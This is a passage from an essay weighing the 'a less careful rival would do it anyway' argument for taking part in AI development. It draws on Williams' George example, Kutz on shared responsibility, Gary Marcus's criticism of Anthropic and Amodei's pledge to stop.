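Some objections to taking part would remain even if *L* were 1 and *k* were 10. George's objection to making weapons is no weaker if his replacement is ten times as keen, although refusing then has worse consequences. On Kutz's account, an engineer still shares responsibility for what the company does. The people a careful company endangers haven't agreed to the risk, even if a careless company would have endangered them more.

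Refusing to take part faces a similar objection. If a careful company really could have prevented a disaster by staying, its refusal to take part would matter little to the people who died. Someone who refuses on principle should accept that people may die as a result, just as Mowshowitz wants those who take part to admit what they are doing.

Pointing to a less careful rival is also too convenient an excuse. When Anthropic spoke of an option to pause AI development, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, wrote in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development* that the company would rush ahead anyway, "hinting at 'least cautious actors' for justification". Marcus was guessing at motives, but a company can always find a competitor that is less careful in some respect, so the existence of one can't by itself justify whatever the company does next.

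One way to judge whether a company is using this argument as an excuse is to ask what would make it stop. In the passage of Amodei's second essay that Lifland quotes, Amodei says he thinks AI can be built safely, but "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't say there that competitors would have to stop first. Taken literally, his statement accepts that there is a point at which a careful company should leave the work to a worse one, and he disagrees with Coxon about whether Anthropic has reached it.
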